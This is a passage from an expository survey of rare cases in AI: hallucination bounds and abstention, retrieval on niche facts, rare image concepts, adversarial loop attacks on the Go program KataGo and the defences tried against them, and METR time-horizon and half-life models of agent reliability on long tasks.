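Kalai and Vempala's original bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one, it subtracts 82 percentage points, which makes the bound too weak to be useful. The bound becomes informative only when possible falsehoods outnumber facts by a much larger factor.

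Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a tighter version that also covers questions and "I don't know" answers. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. The smallest number of wrong answers to any question is w, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, w is 364, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model's error rate is at least 18%. The researchers also showed that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum.

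The result depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- Each answer is random and unrelated to the others, so no pattern helps the model guess.
- The training data contain no errors.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contain mistakes or the questions differ from those in training. But if answers follow a pattern, a model can do better than the bound. In experiments, the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data, so *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treats it as qualitative.

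Kalai and Vempala also stress that the bound does not explain why models would hallucinate about facts that appear many times in their training data. Most published papers appear in several indexes and reference lists, so the false references that Smith and colleagues collected probably have another cause, such as limited model capacity.

### Admitting ignorance

A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. This does not violate the bound, because the model says "I don't know" far more often than the training text does, and this poor calibration makes δ large. A more useful model could answer from a database of known facts and decline all other questions. False statements are therefore not inevitable, but a model that avoids them this way predicts ordinary text less well.

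Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to make them admit uncertainty. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small models that each correctly described 38.8% of the people and things in its test. Gemma-2-9B gave false answers in 58.7% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 30.0%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%. Caution also has a drawback, since GPT-5 mini declined half of the questions.

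Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests discourage this caution. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall in professional and academic fields, likewise penalises wrong guesses more than abstentions.

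### Looking facts up

Abstaining prevents a false statement but doesn't answer the question. Retrieval, in which a model searches for relevant documents before answering, can do both. A model may need to be trained on many documents containing a fact before it can recall it, but retrieval only has to find one.

Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer to each question. Accuracy rose most on rare facts, and the models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. When an ordinary keyword search chose the paragraphs instead, models still improved at every level of rarity, and most on rare facts.

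Recent models show a similar pattern. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions about niche facts, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Without tools, the best model tested scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. With tools such as search, performance was nearly perfect.

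In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on two sets of questions. The models had to answer one set from memory and could search the web for the other.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

The questions differ between the columns, so the gap between them doesn't measure the gain from search. But the 15 models were much closer together when they could search, with accuracy ranging from 60% to 84%, compared with 16% to 76% from memory. A small model that can use a search engine depends much less on what it has stored.

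However, search also works less well for obscure subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that looks up information to answer questions about images. The system got 74.3% right when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when it had fewer than 100. In 26% of 1,200 failures that people examined, the subject was missing from the reference collection. In another 12%, the collection covered the subject but the system failed to find it.

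Some search systems fail on rare names because they rely on neural networks, which also have long-tail problems. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that such systems do much worse than simple keyword matching on questions about particular people and things, and work mainly for names that were common in their training data. A model can also search badly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six AI agents using the same search system. For five of them, 52% to 64% of errors came in searches that never reached the key evidence, and the paper traces these failures to the agents' queries.

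### Rare objects in images

Frequency matters for image recognition too. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images. For models trained on these collections, each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency added about the same amount to accuracy. The pattern held even after the researchers removed the training images most similar to the test images.

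They also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 rare concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. These concepts appear on average about 1,100 times in a collection of 400 million images, according to *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026). The 40 recognition models tested were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on the rare concepts than on ImageNet, a standard test of mostly more familiar objects. The gap was narrowing among larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

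*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) later found that models have trouble with unusual combinations of objects, even when each object is common. The study tested models on generated images of paired objects and measured how strongly the words for each pair were associated in the training captions. Accuracy was 14% higher for the most strongly associated pairs than for the least. Rare combinations in driving pose a similar problem.

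### What a model can infer without having seen it

Evidence from factual recall is a poor guide to rare cases that follow from a more general pattern. Kalai and Vempala separate arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523. A model that has learned how numbers work can judge this inequality correctly without having seen it, and their lower bound on hallucination rates doesn't apply to such facts.

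Many questions are neither wholly arbitrary nor settled by a rule. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for discovery, because they make every unseen statement equally likely to be true. In science, existing knowledge makes some new statements much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. The models recovered some of these results, and they recovered more when a larger share of their training facts appeared only once. That same condition leads to more false statements about arbitrary facts.

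Even an expert on Algerian art could not deduce from other facts that Racim was born on 24 June 1896. But Koopman could respond sensibly to the dog on the leash without having seen such a scene before. Some rare situations depend on an arbitrary fact, such as a local traffic rule, which a system has to know or look up. In other rare situations, the number of similar examples in the training data matters less than how well the system can reason from what it already knows.

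## Go programs that beat champions and lose to unusual positions

Go is a good test of how a program handles unfamiliar cases, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. The best programs play nearly all of these positions better than the best human professionals, but since 2022 researchers have found positions in which the programs make mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

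Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo learns, and what it rarely meets

David Wu created KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, and explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a position, lists promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The program then searches ahead by trying those moves and the likely replies, using the network to judge the resulting positions. The search corrects some of the network's mistakes, so the two together play better than the network alone. KataGo plays itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and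 the player who won. Over repeated rounds, the better network makes the search stronger, which in turn improves the network. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

According to KataGo's training site, volunteers had contributed about 95 million training games by 2026. But in self-play, the network trains mainly on positions that its own style leads to. If neither side plays toward a certain kind of position, the network trains on few examples of it and doesn't lose games by misjudging it. The site's ratings also come only from games between KataGo networks, so they can keep rising while all the networks share the same mistake.

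### Training an opponent to find a weakness

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo by playing against a frozen copy of it, which could not learn from its losses. When the program searched ahead, it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's parameters. The program began by playing randomly, so the researchers matched it first with early, weak versions of KataGo and then with stronger ones.

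The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, although it was trained with 0.13% as much computing power. The researchers then wrote a rule to stop KataGo from passing too soon, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games in the next test. When they trained another opponent against the patched program, the new opponent found a different weakness.

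This opponent lures KataGo into building a large group of stones that forms a closed loop around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often this estimate drops only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Opponent's win rate |
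|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player. Searching about 2,400 times as much reduced its losses to this opponent by only a quarter, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. (With 50 games, the true figure in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

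The opponent beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. A single rating for each player can't represent this circle, which works like rock, paper, scissors.

### People can use the same trick

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and learned to build the loop without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

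Beating KataGo with normal play is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He lost the first game badly and won the other two. He had planned to avoid fights and protect his lead, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported. The two stones were worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin and Pelrine faced bots that were years apart and played under different conditions, but that is unlikely to explain why Shin needed two stones while Pelrine could give away nine.

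### Why the network misjudges a loop

A group of stones is safe if it surrounds two "eyes", which are empty points that the opponent can't fill. Go players have a rule of thumb that an eye is false, meaning it won't last, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. Wu explains that this usually works but can fail when a group loops round on itself, because two eyes that look false may keep the group safe. Loops are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges loops. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

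Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the loop itself matters. They compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the loop in one and broke it in the other. A few parts of a late layer responded very differently to the two positions. Later training to resist the trick changed the same parts.

Loops cause KataGo trouble because they are rare and because what it learned from ordinary groups gives the wrong answer for them. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, since nearly every position in the middle of a game is new to KataGo. It plays these positions superbly because what it learned from others carries over, whereas a lookup table like the one in the worked model could hardly play at all.

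### Defences against the loop

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. But after more training against the improved networks, the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops of stones.

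*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks from this programme and two other defences by training new opponents against each.

| Defended program | Its search per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with more loop training | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| The same network and opponent | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on the latest attacks | 65,536 visits | 56% |
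| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| A program with a different kind of network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest opponent, then trained the opponent to beat the improved KataGo. With 256 visits, each version of KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the opponent it had practised on. But the last opponent still won 42% of games against the final KataGo, after training with about a quarter of the computing power that KataGo had used. More search weakened this attack but did not stop it. Another opponent, which had no access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against the final KataGo when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

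The last row shows a test of whether the network's design causes this weakness. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might make a large loop hard to recognise. The researchers built a program around a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but was still vulnerable to loops. The researchers now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

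They also found an attack that did not involve loops. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This rule hardly ever affects the best move, so the network gets little training on it. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers report that Pelrine could repeat this attack only when KataGo used a single visit. He had more success with loop attacks. One variant took him over 20 attempts to master at 512 visits, while a variant with a bigger loop worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

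*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong discussion of the first attack, raises two possibilities. KataGo may have one or two bugs that extra training could remove, or it may have so many errors that a new opponent can always find another. The 2024 results fit the second possibility better. All the opponents in the nine rounds used loops, but the loops differed in size, location and the stones inside them. These differences are minor to a human player, but the network seems to have treated the loops almost as separate problems, so fixing one did little to fix the next.

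In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully, if someone found a way to produce the attacks with less computing power.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, describes a network that combines transformer and convolutional layers. On 24 recorded games by Wang's opponent, this design reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But the researchers did not train a new opponent against their network, and earlier defences also looked good until someone trained new opponents against them.

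KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says the new network misreads complicated fights less often. That claim is about ordinary games, and the 2024 attacks predate the new network, so they can't show how it would fare against an opponent trained to beat it. Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it once got wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because loops can combine with so many other features of a fight that some combination will always be missing from the training data.

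Research on other games gives mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods that train a player against a varied population of opponents, a remedy Tseng and colleagues had suggested. These players were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a purpose-trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that card-game programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though it ran that test only once per program.

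The result for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, was more encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that the longer a program trained by self-play, the less an opponent trained specifically to beat it could win. The program's training method, unlike KataGo's, is designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A better opponent might still find weaknesses that the test missed.

### How the frequency of positions affects larger networks

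A larger network might learn rare positions that a smaller one can't. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied this in four simpler games, using AlphaZero, the DeepMind method that KataGo builds on.

When board positions in Connect Four and Pentago were ranked by how often they occurred, their frequencies followed a power law with exponents between about 0.8 and 1.0. This is mostly because each move multiplies the number of possible positions, which makes each one rarer. Random play produces a similar pattern. With an exponent of 1, the positions ranked 1,001 to 10,000 come up about as often in total as those ranked 101 to 1,000. Rare positions therefore remain important as a group until the game runs out of positions.

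In Connect Four, the networks predicted the winner best in the most frequent positions. These come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by calculation, so frequency mattered more than difficulty. Larger networks made smaller errors, as the quanta model suggests, although errors rose gradually as positions became rarer, instead of jumping at a certain level of rarity.

In Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, larger networks played worse beyond a certain size. Players remove pieces in both games, so many games end in the same few nearly empty boards. When Oware positions are ranked by how often they occur, these late positions make up over 80% of those beyond about the hundredth. The larger networks became better at judging late positions and worse at judging openings. The largest judged openings fairly well early in training, then lost much of that ability.

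This was a bad trade, because even a simple search can solve most endgames, while a poor opening can lose the game. Neumann and Gros suggest that openings are easier to forget because their correct values change as the program improves, while those of endgame positions stay fixed. But removing all the late positions from training did not fix the problem, so the explanation is incomplete. They did not train networks on Go, where the board stays full and endings rarely repeat. Their results still show that a larger network may use its extra capacity on frequent positions that hardly affect who wins.

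### Failures found by search and failures met by chance

Wang and colleagues conclude that excellent average performance does not rule out terrible failures. Their results could also mean that such failures matter only when someone looks for them. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the loop before they trained a program to find weaknesses.

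Both readings can be right because they concern different ways of choosing positions. If a loop that KataGo misjudges arose in one ordinary game in a million, KataGo would lose about one game in a million because of it, too few to show up in its rating. An opponent who knows how to steer the game towards a loop can produce one almost every time, so the same weakness appears nearly a million times as often.

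Ordinary games can therefore limit the estimate of how often KataGo loses this way, but only against similar players. If it played a million such games without such a loss, the 3/n rule would put the rate below three in a million. A trained opponent can reveal that a weakness exists and how much computing power it takes to find, but its 97% win rate doesn't measure how often ordinary players would run into the loop. Importance sampling can't convert the win rate into that frequency, because nobody knows how often people would choose this opponent's strange moves by accident.

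The worst case matters more when someone is trying to cause it. Rain falls regardless of where a self-driving car is weakest, but a fraudster will look for the transaction that a bank's software misjudges. A rare failure can also become common once people hear about it. Finding the loop took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but Pelrine learned it from the game records alone.

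The attackers could also play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, an advantage that a developer could take away. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a system while attackers are still learning to exploit it. That would make an exploit harder to find, but it may not protect a system that shares weaknesses with a public one. Wang's attacking program, trained only against KataGo, beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, although both are superhuman.

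## AI agents on long software tasks: how small error rates add up

A long task gives a system many chances to meet a case it handles badly. Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own, gets 99% of its steps right, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. It will complete 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. Since 2023, the software tasks that the best agents can complete about half the time have grown from ones that take people a few minutes to ones that take about a week, although by this arithmetic a failure rate that looks small on short tasks should keep agents from doing work that takes people days.

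### How METR measures time horizons

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR. By January 2026, METR had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one-second decisions to projects of more than 20 hours.

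METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, then uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For example, successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The professionals receive the same instructions as the agents and don't know the project beforehand, so someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

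Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and an automatic scorer passes or fails each attempt. METR then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β = 1.

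The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that the tasks are tidier than most real work. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents did worse on messier tasks.

### How fast horizons have grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% horizons of 3.6 minutes for a late-2023 version of GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A trend fitted from 2023 onward has a doubling time of 4.3 months.

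Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Alexander Barry (2026) reports in a research note for METR that one change to the data would almost double the model's 80% horizon to over two hours, so the original figure must be a little over one hour.

These values are rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When Barry left out the few tasks with public solutions, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

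In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update includes longer tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks about a working week long, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

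### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggests a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. He supposes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that if it has not failed so far, its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is always the same. (Minutes here are minutes of human working time.) The hazard rate would be constant if a task consisted of many small steps in a row, all necessary and equally risky.

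With a constant hazard, success decays like a radioactive substance. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length T, it completes a quarter of tasks of length 2T and an eighth of tasks of length 3T. In general,

success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks completes 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would complete two days' work only 25% of the time.

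Solving the equation for t gives the horizon for a success rate q, which is T × ln(q)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 × T. The table gives the results for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last two columns give the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the stricter horizon reaching it.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon for this agent | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4.3 months |
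|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 19 months | 12 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes | 43 months | 26 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute | 66 months | 41 months |

Beyond 90% reliability, each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%) divides an agent's horizon, the length of task it can complete at that reliability, by about ten. The horizon must then double about 3.3 times to return to its earlier length. That takes about 23 months if it doubles every seven months, 14 months if it doubles every 4.3 months and 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. If progress continues at the same pace, each additional nine takes equally long, as in Karpathy's account of driving.

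The model fitted the data METR had in 2025 about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. In the model, halving the hazard doubles every horizon, which explained why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days.

### Failures on easy tasks

Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For Opus 4.6, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's curve gives just over one hour, only about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

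Part of this gap comes from how METR fits its curve. Barry points out that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. METR's curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon rose to over two hours and its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, which brings the ratio close to a quarter.

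Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Barry estimates that one person's time on a task is within a factor of three of the true length in only 80% of cases. If a task labelled as one hour really takes four, an agent's failure on it is counted as a failure on a short task.

Even so, some failures on easy tasks are genuine, and they limit how reliable an agent can become. In one of his alternative curves, Barry capped success at 99.5%, loosely based on research suggesting that people fail at one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks. If we add this cap to Ord's model, an agent with a 12-hour half-life has a 99% horizon of five minutes instead of ten. It has no 99.9% horizon, however low its hazard on long tasks, because its success rate is below 99.9% even on the shortest ones.

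Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose again. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

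This affects estimates of high-reliability horizons, which often fall within that range. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, Ord's model predicts a failure rate of 0.2% on 2-minute tasks and 2.8% on 30-minute tasks. If these tasks are about equally hard, the failure rates should be similar, and a small improvement could move the 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Agents might then reach some nines of reliability much sooner than the steady schedule implies, and others much later.

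### Whether the hazard changes during a task

An agent's success rate could also fall slowly with task length because the hazard declines as a task goes on. Statisticians often model a changing hazard with a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the timescale. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ = 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

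*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026 and found κ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February, Ord withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis, writing of AI agents that "their hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on."

A falling hazard rate makes high reliability take longer to reach because, for a given 50% horizon, more of the failures happen early, on short tasks. The 99% horizon is about 1/110 of the 50% horizon with κ = 0.9 and about 1/1,160 with κ = 0.6, compared with 1/70 in Ord's original model. If κ stays the same as agents improve, each additional nine of reliability takes 16 to 24 months at a 4.3-month doubling time, instead of 14.

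Human success rates fall even more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours. If their risk of failure had been the same in every minute of a task, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which leaves one in 256.) People may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, but the data also pool people of different ability, which can produce the same slow decline.

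Ord noted in 2025 that mixing tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest. It completes 41% of four-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant overall, it would complete 17% of eight-hour tasks (41% squared). It actually completes 29%, because almost all of its successes at that length come from the easier tasks. The overall hazard therefore falls even though it is constant within every task.

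METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty for a given agent. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have passed all six attempts on only one task in 64. Many failures are therefore tied to particular tasks, which suggests that the agent lacks something those tasks require rather than failing at random.

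### What Zhao proved and tested

Zhao proved that a success curve of METR's kind usually can't show how the hazard changes within a task. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a falling, constant or rising hazard can each produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. So Opus 4.6's ratio of about a tenth doesn't show that its hazard declines. In Zhao's model, a ratio above a quarter would imply a rising hazard, but no ratio could prove a falling one. Hamilton's Weibull fits have the same limitation.

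Repeated attempts at a task can help show whether an agent's hazard changes as it works. If the hazard is constant, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same difficulty, since both cover two hours of work. If the hazard rises during a task, two successes on the one-hour task are more likely. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a declining hazard. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest agents. In the newer release, they pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five agents with enough data, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

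The comparison assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption on an artificial problem in which a model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it and adds to it, using numbers from two lists. Every step has a known answer. Zhao gave the open model Qwen3-8B 100 such problems eight times each, first with 24 steps and then with 48. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions.

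Qwen3-8B got the 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took the test with 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer version. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

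In Zhao's tests, the same steps became harder when they were part of a longer task. METR's data record only whether an agent finished, so we can't tell from them whether this also happens in software work. Zhao tested two fairly small models on one problem that involved no tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a leading agent writing code.

### Reports of a faster decline

Some 2026 studies report that agents' success falls faster than Ord's model predicts. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They concluded that reliability fell faster than a geometric decline, in which every step has the same chance of success.

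They based this mainly on two weak models, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo. For Qwen3 30B, they assumed that a long task has four times as many steps as a short one. The table applies the same assumption to six of the models.

| Model | Success on short tasks | Geometric prediction for long tasks | Actual success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
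| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |

Eight of the ten models, including the three best on the longest tasks, did better than the geometric prediction. Mistral Nemo fell short of it only on medium-length tasks. The factor of four is doubtful, because short tasks took people up to five minutes and long ones took 30 minutes to two hours, at least six times as long. With a factor of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B falls to 19%, and that model also did better than predicted.

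The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an AI agent needs. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

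Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested agents on artificial tasks with a known number of steps. In one, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four links, but its success rate fell to 67% with eight and 27% with 16. A geometric decline would have given 45% with 16 links (67% squared), so its success fell faster than geometrically. Across all the tasks, however, a geometric curve fit best of three candidates for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

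Mittal also found that accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Early mistakes could cause this drop without new mistakes becoming more likely. When an agent tracks account balances, for example, one early mistake makes later balances wrong even if the agent does every later sum correctly. Mittal found that the first error typically came about a third of the way through and that agents rarely recovered from it.

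The nine models in Mittal's study included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were old by 2026. Neither study tested a leading 2026 model, so their results provide little evidence about agents that can complete a week of programming.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Multiplying success rates assumes that a mistake is final. In programming it often isn't, because the agent can see from a compile error or a failed test that something is wrong. If it can find and fix the problem, only the mistakes it misses or can't undo lower its chance of success.

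Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps in a 1,000-step task, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the result.

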